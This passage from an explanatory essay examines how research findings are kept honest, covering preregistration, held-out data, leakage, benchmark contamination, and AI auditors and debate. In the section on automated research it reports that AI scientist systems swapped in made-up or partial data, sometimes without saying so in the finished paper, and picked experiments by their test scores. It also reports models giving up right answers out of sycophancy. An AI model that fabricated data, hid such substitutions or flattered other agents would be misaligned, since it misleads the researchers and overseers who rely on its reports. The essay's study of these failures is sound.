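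Freedom to choose the main outcome could account for the whole difference. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, 48% to 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, about the same share as before 2000.

But the comparison can't show that registration caused the fall, because every unregistered trial was also older. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations. For example, similar shares of the earlier and later trials compared the treatment with a placebo. They concede that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and that the institute had become more involved in running trials.

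By a rough count from their list, 16 of the earlier trials but only four of the later ones had an indirect main outcome, such as blood pressure or artery width, which may be easier to improve than survival. This difference doesn't explain the fall, because among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, seven of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. They registered before publication, but not necessarily before anyone had seen any data.

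Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The problem here is that researchers choose whether to submit a registered report. Those who are testing a risky hypothesis or repeating a study they doubt gain more from guaranteed publication than those who expect a clear success. Registered reports may therefore contain more wrong hypotheses.

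The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. If researchers reported every test as planned,

share of positive results = power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior)

With 80% power, at most 80% of studies would produce positive results, even if every hypothesis were true. To reach 96%, psychologists would need at least 96% power and almost no wrong hypotheses. Studies with 90% power and a 5% significance threshold would produce 44% positive results if about 46% of the hypotheses were true. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (Haeffel, 2022) calls the field's record "an extraordinary winning streak". Many negative results must be missing from standard papers or have turned positive during the analysis, but we don't know how many of them registered reports would recover.

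Randomized trials would give a better answer. The Center for Open Science is recruiting journals for trials of a related policy through *The Registered Revisions Project*. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a review presented in June 2026, still described the evidence on registered reports in psychology as limited.

### Registered in name only

A plan restrains a researcher only if somebody compares it with the finished paper. The best-known failure to make that comparison involved a paper on the benefits of rigorous methods. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported an 86% replication rate for 16 new findings and credited practices such as preregistration and large samples. One co-author was the head of the Center for Open Science, which promotes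 preregistration and announced the paper in a post called *The reforms are working*. Another was Leif Nelson, one of the three researchers who had named p-hacking.

In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that the project hadn't originally set out to study replicability, and that its authors had not preregistered those analyses, though they claimed to have. The original question was whether simply studying an effect makes it shrink. According to *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), when the critics asked whether a preregistration covered the main analyses, the project's authors couldn't say at first.

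The journal, Nature Human Behaviour, retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" (quoted in Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). Jessica, who reviewed the paper for the investigation, had also looked for the preregistrations of its pilot studies and found only a handful.

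The retraction removes one piece of evidence that rigorous methods make findings more replicable, but it doesn't show that those methods are ineffective. It also shows that peer reviewers can accept a paper's claim to be preregistered without finding the plan. Outsiders could discover the mismatch because the project's files were public. In a comment on Jessica's post, Gelman noted that many published papers have similar faults and are never retracted, so the journal had held this one to a higher standard.

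Departing from a plan is sometimes justified. If the maths exam turns out to contain a misprinted question, the school should drop that question and explain why. It should also report the result with the question included, so readers can see whether the change mattered.

### What a good plan can't fix

Szollosi and colleagues object that preregistration can't repair a bad theory. They are right, and it can't repair a bad study design either. Preregistration protects the meaning of a p-value, but a p-value can't show why two groups differ. The company with the mentoring programme could have registered its comparison in January, followed the plan exactly and still concluded that mentoring keeps people from leaving. The plan itself would have included the mistake of counting early leavers as people who chose not to join.

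A registered report offers some protection here, because a reviewer might ask, before the company collects any data, when people join the programme. Gelman suggests that preregistration also helps indirectly, by making it harder to get impressive results from a poor study and so giving researchers less reason to run one. Jessica is more sceptical, and advises researchers to preregister if they find it helpful but not to expect a few rituals to produce solid science.

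Others share Gelman and Loken's worry that researchers will explore less. The rules allow exploration, and the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* promises "complete flexibility to report serendipitous findings". But planning takes time, and researchers may stop looking for exploratory results if journals value them less.

### Registering after the answer is known

A time stamp proves that a plan existed before the paper, but not that it existed before the result. This mattered less when results took months of data collection, because a researcher who registered early usually couldn't know the answer. With an existing dataset and an AI analyst, she can run a hundred analyses in minutes, register the one she likes and then run it again as if for the first time.

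Suppose there is no real effect, but a researcher privately tries 20 analyses and one comes out significant by chance. If she then registers that analysis as her plan and reruns it on the same data, it will be significant every time, whereas on new data it would be significant only 5% of the time.

The same problem affects experiments that use AI models in place of human participants. Horton, Filippas and Manning argued in 2023 that preregistration has little value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that the low cost makes it more necessary, since nothing else discourages a researcher from searching for the result she wants. The low cost also lets sceptics check a result, but rerunning the published code doesn't reveal the prompts and models that the researcher tried and dropped.

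Vaccaro shows how much room there is for such a search. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. To test whether language models do the same, Vaccaro combined nine models, three descriptions of the model's role, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of one experiment. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could test many models and report only three, from different companies, that all show human-like anchoring, and readers would take this for a robust finding.

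### What to register in an experiment with AI agents

Vaccaro lists 31 ways in which a researcher could steer such an experiment, in seven groups.

| Part of the experiment | What the plan should fix | How a researcher could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, exact version, randomness settings, computing budget, fine-tuning | Allow more computation in one condition |
| Set-up | Memory, tools, system instructions, number and roles of agents, timing and batching | Clear the memory only when that helps |
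| Prompt | Exact wording, examples, length, retrieved documents, order of instructions | Reword it until the effect appears |
| Design | Tasks, test items, number of runs per condition | Drop awkward test items afterwards |
| Replies | Coding rules, treatment of refusals, validity checks, retries | Retry only the replies that hurt the hypothesis |
| Analysis | Outcome, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of measures, exclusions | Report the best of several measures |
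| Reporting | All models, prompts and pilot studies | Present a lucky find as a prediction |

The plan should contain the full text of each prompt, because small changes in wording can alter the results. It can include conditional rules, such as using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot study is above 90%. To claim that a finding holds across models, a researcher has to name all the models beforehand and report the results for each.

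In Vaccaro's template, researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried before registering, and whether the results influenced their hypothesis. This is the most direct way to address private searching, but it depends on their honesty. Vaccaro acknowledges that people can lie, though a public record makes lying riskier.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a method that depends less on honesty. It applies to studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. Suppose a researcher wants to show that her diet programme works. She gives people's food diaries to a model and asks whether they ate less afterwards. If she doesn't like the answer, she can reword the prompt or change a setting and try again. Under the proposed method, she would instead:

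1. Develop the prompt, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister them, with a rule that defines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

She can't tune the prompt to a model that hasn't been released yet. The rule in the second step has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. Otherwise she could reject releases until one gave the answer she wanted.

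Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The researchers assumed that people had written all of them, because today's public language models didn't exist yet. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Nobody had taken part in a diet programme, and across the full dataset of 9,161 pairs, people ate fewer calories on the second day half the time.

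The researchers tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on 20 models from four companies. Some configurations were slanted, such as one that described the diet programme as promising. Others only changed the format, for example by giving the model ten items at once. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Then they checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

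| Task | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |

Most of these comparisons used models that already existed. To test the method itself, the researchers preregistered it on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration, failed on Grok 4.20.

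That is a small sample, and six of the seven involved the same 100 pairs of diaries. It also departs slightly from the plan, because GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before the registration and wasn't among the earlier models the plan listed. Thomas and colleagues disclose this, and the departure didn't help them. If they had started from the previous release, GPT 5.3 Chat, all five successful manipulations would have failed on Grok 4.20.

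The method should also detect real effects. To test this, the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a second run of the same model did. The wait between registration and the next eligible release was also short, with a median of about ten days.

### What gets through

Roughly a quarter of the manipulations survived, and the reasons seem to differ between the two tasks. In the diary task, luck probably explains most of the result. A model that tossed a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. In Thomas and colleagues' published results, 44 of the 184 valid runs, or 24%, reached it. A configuration that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, so success on one model barely predicted success on another. Many of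 these "manipulations" were probably noise, which any fresh test would have blocked about as well. The researchers chose the low threshold to detect small shifts. They calculated that a standard significance test would require 59%.

The reviews are better evidence that some manipulations really carry over to the next model, and waiting for that model doesn't help when the two share a weakness. Only 12% of all valid runs reached the 3% threshold, but 26% of the successful manipulations succeeded again on the next model. Four of the six that carried over gave the model ten reviews at a time. With one of these four configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 3% of the reviews as AI-written and its successor in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 13%.

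A result that passes this test therefore deserves less trust than one from an ordinary preregistered study with new data. Suppose a determined researcher can get a positive result on current models for all 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Without the test, 10% of her positive findings are true. If testing on the next model rules out 73% of the false findings and confirms 80 of the true ones, 243 false findings remain, so 25% of the findings she has left are true. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the figure was 64%.

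She could also register several plans privately and publish only the one that works. If each plan independently has a 27% chance of surviving, at least one of three will survive 61% of the time. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Center for Open Science's registry eventually makes every plan public. Requiring the result to hold on the next two eligible models would help more, at least against manipulations that succeed by luck.

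The method doesn't help when an AI analyst only runs ordinary statistics on existing numbers, because a regression gives the same answer whichever model writes the code. It also doesn't protect against noise in the data. If the second day had happened to be lower in 60 of the 100 pairs of diaries, every accurate model, old or new, would have found that people ate less on the second day, and only more diaries could show that this was chance.

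## How far can held-out data be trusted?

Held-out data is kept out of every step of building an explanation and used only to test it. For example, a researcher who can't collect more food diaries can set aside some of those she has before looking at them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning depends on "one simple trick", which is to split the data this way. The method is sound, but in practice people reuse the held-out data or let information from it leak into the rest.

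### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a hospital has the records of 10,000 patients and wants to predict who will be readmitted within a month. An analyst shuffles the records and divides them into 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. She fits 50 models to the training data. Because a model's score on that data could come from overfitting, she compares the models on the validation data and picks the best, which is right 83% of the time. That figure is probably too high as well, for the same reason that the best of the 20 tutoring trials exaggerated the effect on exam marks. She therefore runs the chosen model once on the test data and reports that score, which is 81%.

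A single use of the test data gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy because the model was already fixed. If the model is right about 80% of all patients in the population, it has an 80% chance of being right about each patient in a random test set, so the average score over all possible test sets is 80%. Any one score can still differ from 80%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for 2,000 test patients and 4 points for 100.

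If the 81% disappoints her and she goes back to improve the model, the test set becomes a second validation set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that people rarely use held-out data only once.

### Testing many candidates

Reuse does limited harm if the analyst lists all her candidates beforehand. For one fixed model and n test cases, the chance that its test accuracy misses its true accuracy by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With k models, the chance that at least one misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting 2k × e^(−2nt²) equal to a small probability d and solving for t gives

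error ≤ √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

for all k models at once, with probability at least 1 − d. The table shows this limit in percentage points for d = 0.05.

| Candidates fixed in advance | 100 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.6 | 3.0 |

The number of candidates matters less than one might expect, because it appears inside a logarithm. The number of test cases matters much more.

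With a small test set, the error can still be large. Suppose 1,000 programs answer 100 yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the 1,000 will typically score a little over three standard deviations above average, or about 66%, but it will be right only half the time on new questions. With 10,000 questions, the best would score about 51.6%.

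### Choosing the next model after seeing the score

The bound applies only if the list of candidates doesn't depend on the test data. Suppose someone takes the about 460 coin-tossing programs that scored above 50% on the 100 questions and lets them vote on each answer. The programs average about 54% on those questions. Their majority vote is right about 97% of the time on the same questions, but only half the time on new ones. The vote adds just one candidate to the original 1,000, yet its test score is 47 points too high, which is twice the error the bound allows for 1,001 candidates fixed in advance.

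As with forking paths, a valid bound has to count every model the analyst might have built if the test results had been different. Suppose she tests 100 models on 10,000 cases and learns only whether each one passed. Those 100 answers could lead her to 2^100 different final models, which gives a bound of 6.0 points, compared with 2.0 for 100 models fixed in advance. If she sees each exact score, each test has 10,001 possible answers and the bound rises to 21.5 points. These are worst cases, but the bound is smaller when each test reveals less.

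Dwork and colleagues built a "reusable holdout" on this principle. The analyst can do whatever she likes with the training data, but she can reach the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout:

1. She submits a model, and the program compares its training score with its held-out score.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, so she learns almost nothing about the held-out data.
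3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A simulation tested this on pure noise, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases, 10,000 random variables and random labels. The simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the best 500. Measured accuracy on an ordinary held-out set was over 63%, when the true figure was 50%. Thresholdout, which treated training and held-out scores within about 4 points of each other as close, gave an estimate within about 4 points of the true figure. When 20 of the variables were linked to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

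The mathematical guarantee requires a lot of data. According to their theorem, being 95% sure that 100 answers are all within 10 points of the truth takes about 1.4 million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. Testing each model on its own fresh set of 415 cases would give the same assurance with 41,500 cases in total. The method needs less data than fresh sets only when the number of questions is very large. A million answers would take about 2.8 million cases, compared with 875 million for fresh sets. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in the experiment.

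### Reuse has done less harm than feared

For years, researchers developed image-recognition models by testing them repeatedly on the same two picture collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test pictures for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

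The pattern of losses across models doesn't fit test-set reuse, although reuse would be expected to cause a loss like this. If researchers had been fitting their models to quirks of the old test pictures, the later models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from more of this tuning.

| Model | Old test pictures | New test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
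| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, best on old pictures | 82.9% | 72.2% |

The improvement was larger on the new pictures for both CIFAR-10 (18.0 points against 9.9) and ImageNet (28.2 against 26.4). The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. They had paid workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given object. When they built another ImageNet test set from the pictures workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. But they can't rule out that reuse of the original test set had lowered every model's accuracy on new pictures by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

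Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder pictures by using 120 competitions on Kaggle. Contestants could repeatedly see their score on one part of the test data, while a second part, usually chosen at random, decided the winner. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions. Even among the top entries, any overfitting typically amounted to less than 1 point of accuracy. The exceptions usually had very small test sets or a split that wasn't random. In one, the organizers had split brain recordings from seven people by person.

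Nobody has established why reuse does so little harm. One explanation is that researchers mostly react to a test score only when it beats the previous best, so they learn little from the other scores. Thresholdout is designed to limit information in a similar way. Another explanation is that researchers try a narrow range of models, and testing similar models adds less risk. In the extreme case, testing 1,000 copies of one model is no riskier than testing it once. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that ImageNet models make many of the same mistakes, and used this to improve the guarantee about fourfold.

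Both explanations depend on how people happened to work. Kaggle contestants also knew that a hidden score would decide the prize, so they had a reason not to tune their models to the visible one. A researcher who reports the score she tuned for has no such reason. An AI system that selects among thousands of programs by their test scores may behave more like the person who let the coin-tossers vote.

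### Information that crosses the split

Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model or analyst before the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews that had found it in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They distinguish eight types:

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
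| No separate test data | Reporting accuracy on the training data |
| Preparing the data before splitting it | Filling in missing values from averages that include test cases |
| Choosing variables before splitting | Picking the genes that best track a disease in all patients |
| Duplicates | The same scan in both parts |
| A variable that gives the answer away | Predicting high blood pressure from use of blood-pressure drugs |
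| Training on the future | Testing on 2010 after training on data up to 2015 |
| Related cases | Tissue samples from one patient in both parts |
| An unrepresentative test | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

The third type can make a model look accurate even when the data contain no signal. Suppose 100 patients, half of them ill, each have 10,000 measurements that are pure noise. An analyst finds the 20 measurements most strongly related to the illness in all 100 patients, and only then splits the patients into training and test halves. A model that combines those 20 measurements will classify more than 90% of the test patients correctly. If she had chosen the measurements using only the training half, the model would have classified about half of the test patients correctly.

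Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. According to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, all four had leakage. One team had filled in missing values using training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used variables that stood in for the outcome. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. The errors were in the data and code, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

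The same website keeps a running list, which had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list can't show how common leakage is, because it leaves out fields where reviewers found no problems and fields where nobody has looked. A listed paper's conclusion may also be correct even though its evidence doesn't support it. But the errors can go unnoticed for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in Nature that was cited over 600 times before anyone discovered leakage in it.

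Leakage seems to be a larger danger than reuse. In the competitions, overfitting from reuse lowered the leaders' scores by about a point at most, while in the civil war papers leakage accounted for the main finding. The comparison isn't quite fair, because competition organizers hide the test answers, while most scientists have the whole dataset. Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to answer 21 questions about how they kept the test data separate. Answering them helps an honest researcher notice a mistake, but outsiders still need her data and code to verify the answers.

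### Models that have read the test

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, which may include the questions and answers of a public test. Researchers call this form of leakage contamination, and the people running the test may be unable to detect it.

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming. Its 500 tasks come from real problems in 12 public software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported two separate faults in the test.

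One fault was in the checks. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the checks were too narrow and rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the checks tested for things the description hadn't asked for. One task described a single problem, but its checks covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

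The 59.4% applies only to those 138 difficult tasks, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model could honestly score at most 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

The other fault was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini produced details of both the repair and the description when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that those tasks were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show how much of their scores came from memorization.

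Faulty checks lower scores and contamination raises them. They need different remedies, because a model would still remember the answers after the checks were corrected, and new private tasks could still have faulty checks. The two faults also interact. To pass one task, a model had to add a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A better programmer with no memory of the project could have failed the same task.

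OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### What a passed test leaves open

A held-out test can be free of leakage and still mislead people about what a model has learned. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner. A model that relies on the mark will predict pneumonia well. If the hospital splits its images at random, the mark will be as useful in the test set as in the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which models trained to detect pneumonia at one hospital failed on images from another, because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produced them.

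A held-out test also cannot establish a cause. The misleading gap in the mentoring example would appear in both halves of a random split. To find out whether mentoring makes employees more likely to stay, the company would have to choose at random who gets a mentor.

Different kinds of held-out data expose different mistakes:

| Held-out data | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
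| A random part of the same dataset | Overfitting | Shortcuts that run through the whole dataset |
| Later data from the same place | Training on the future, patterns that fade | Shortcuts that last |
| Data from a new site | Shortcuts peculiar to the first site | Shortcuts common to both sites |
| Events that haven't happened yet | Any prior knowledge of the answers | Wrong causes that still predict well |

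Which held-out data to use depends on the claim. A hospital that will use a model only on its own patients needs to test it on its own later patients, and a failure elsewhere may not matter. A company that wants to sell the model to other hospitals needs data from several of them. Tests of a language model need to use events later than its training data, which may otherwise contain the outcomes. Events that haven't happened yet can't be in that data, just as nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet.

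Forecasts are slow to check. Getting eight of ten yes/no forecasts right is a good result, but someone guessing by coin toss would do at least as well 5.5% of the time.

### Explaining a single event

Many explanations concern something that happened only once, such as the failure of a particular bank, so there is no second sample to hold out. The bound on test error also loses its meaning, because it assumes that test cases and future cases come from the same source. *We should avoid the assumption of data-generating probability distributions in social settings* (2024) questions that assumption for social data in general.

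An investigator can still hold out evidence about the event. Suppose one explanation for a bank run is a rumour posted at 3 p.m., and another is a large customer's withdrawal that morning. Before opening the hourly records, the investigator writes down what each explanation predicts. Withdrawals by other customers should rise after 3 p.m. if the rumour started the run, and earlier if the large withdrawal did. Suppose a rise that began only after 3 p.m. has a 90% chance under the first explanation and a 10% chance under the second. Finding such a rise multiplies the odds in favour of the rumour by nine. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand and were the only possibilities, the rumour would now have a probability of 90%. In practice, there may be a third explanation that nobody has thought of.

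The test works only if whoever proposed the explanations hadn't seen the records. A language model may have been trained on news reports that describe those records, in which case its "prediction" is recalled from training.

She can also turn the explanation into a general claim. If rumours cause runs, banks that faced similar rumours should have lost more deposits than comparable banks that didn't. She should decide which banks count as comparable before looking at their deposits. A positive result would make the explanation of this failure more plausible but wouldn't prove it, since rumours could cause most runs and still have had nothing to do with this one.

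Sometimes all the evidence is already public and there are no comparable cases to test an explanation on. The explanation may still be right, but the fact that it fits what its author already knew is only weak support.

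## Can a second person or a second AI catch the error?

When nobody can collect new data to test an explanation, a reader can still ask another person or AI to look for mistakes in it. This is called adversarial checking. How much it helps depends on what the checker can see and whether the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the author.

### Four faults in automated research

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a machine-learning project from a research question to a finished paper. The systems' language models might have memorized public datasets, so the researchers invented a task. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decided whether to accept or reject it. For example, a rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and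 a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learned the rule from labelled examples.

The researchers looked for four faults, the first of which was choosing easy datasets. They gave each system a list of 20 datasets with the best earlier score on each, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it was shown the earlier scores and 18% when it wasn't.

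To check for data leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect program would score about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up new data, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the substitution.

The researchers also gave the systems two equally good measures of accuracy and added errors that lowered the score on one of them. They found no sign that either system picked the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the measures in the list, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both measures with others.

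The last fault was using test scores to choose which experiment to report. The researchers took five experiments from each project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores and had each system choose again.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
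|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems favoured experiments with good test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly. A careful person might also avoid an experiment that did well in training but badly in the test, since it looks overfitted. But she would then need fresh data for the score she reports. Both systems ran on language models that are now old, so the systems may choose differently with newer ones.

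### Why selective reporting leaves no trace

Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find these faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. With only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. With the code and the logs, which record each step the system took, it was right 74.0% of the time. Its accuracy in detecting selection by test score rose from 53.5% to 70.0%.

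A more capable auditor might have done better with some of the papers, but selective reporting can leave no error in the text to catch. Suppose one analyst writes a single program that gets 66 of 100 yes/no questions right, and another keeps the best of 1,000 coin-tossing programs, which also gets 66 right. Both can truthfully write "Our program answered 66% of the test questions correctly", though only the first result is evidence of skill. The second analyst left out the other 999 programs, so even a perfect reader couldn't tell the two results apart. The reviewers who passed most of Miao and colleagues' steered analyses had the same problem.

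The auditing experiment is limited because the researchers planted some of the faults by hand, and natural ones may be harder to spot. They also supplied the logs and code together, so it isn't clear how much each helped. And a log doesn't show what the analyst tried in other sessions.

### Two checkers with one blind spot

Adding a second checker seems an obvious way to catch what the first one missed. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss

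0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

or 4% of errors. Now suppose that 10% of errors are ones that neither can spot, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same textbook. Each checker still misses 20% overall, so each must miss one in nine of the remaining errors, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20. Together they miss

0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 0.11

or 11%, nearly three times as many. More checkers hardly help after that:

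| Number of checkers | Errors all of them miss, if independent | Errors all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one test with three wrong answers per question, two related Llama models from Meta chose the same wrong answer in 97% of these cases, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Errors also matched more often between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Someone who replaces a weak AI checker with a strong one should therefore expect it to make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them to match those of the model it checks.

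*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap comes from giving weaker models an equal vote. The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively "know" the answers. That figure means little by itself, because on questions with four options, a group of 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

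The choice of the second model can matter a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had models answer hard science questions five times each and compared every answer from one model with every answer from another. Among comparisons with at least one wrong answer, the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 46.5% down to 2.1% across four example pairs. This share also falls when one model is rarely wrong, so a low share doesn't always mean that the two models reach their answers differently.

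In these studies, models answered the same questions separately. A checker sees the first answer, which may sway it, but it may also find a flaw in an argument more easily than it could solve the problem itself. The overlap in the models' answers is therefore only a rough guide to how many errors a second model would miss as a checker.

### Two models argue before a judge

Debate is meant to draw useful criticism from models whose answers a person can't check herself. Two models, often copies of one model, argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to settle the point they disagree on, not understand the whole subject.

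In the mentoring example, one model would argue that the programme keeps people from leaving, and the other would point out that 200 people had left before it began. The judge would then only have to confirm the flaw.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about long stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge couldn't read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% with neither. The models are now far out of date, and the set-up favoured debate because the judge lacked a text that the debaters could quote.

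Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues had weak models judge stronger ones on more kinds of task, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate again did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics questions, the results were mixed. Debate also did better than a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Such an adviser is fairly easy to beat, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

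In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. The benefit was larger for people who already held mainstream views than for sceptics.

Debate works less well without a separate judge. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield let models discuss a question among themselves and revise their answers. Accuracy sometimes fell as the discussion went on because models often gave up a right answer after reading another model's wrong argument, apparently out of sycophancy towards the other model.

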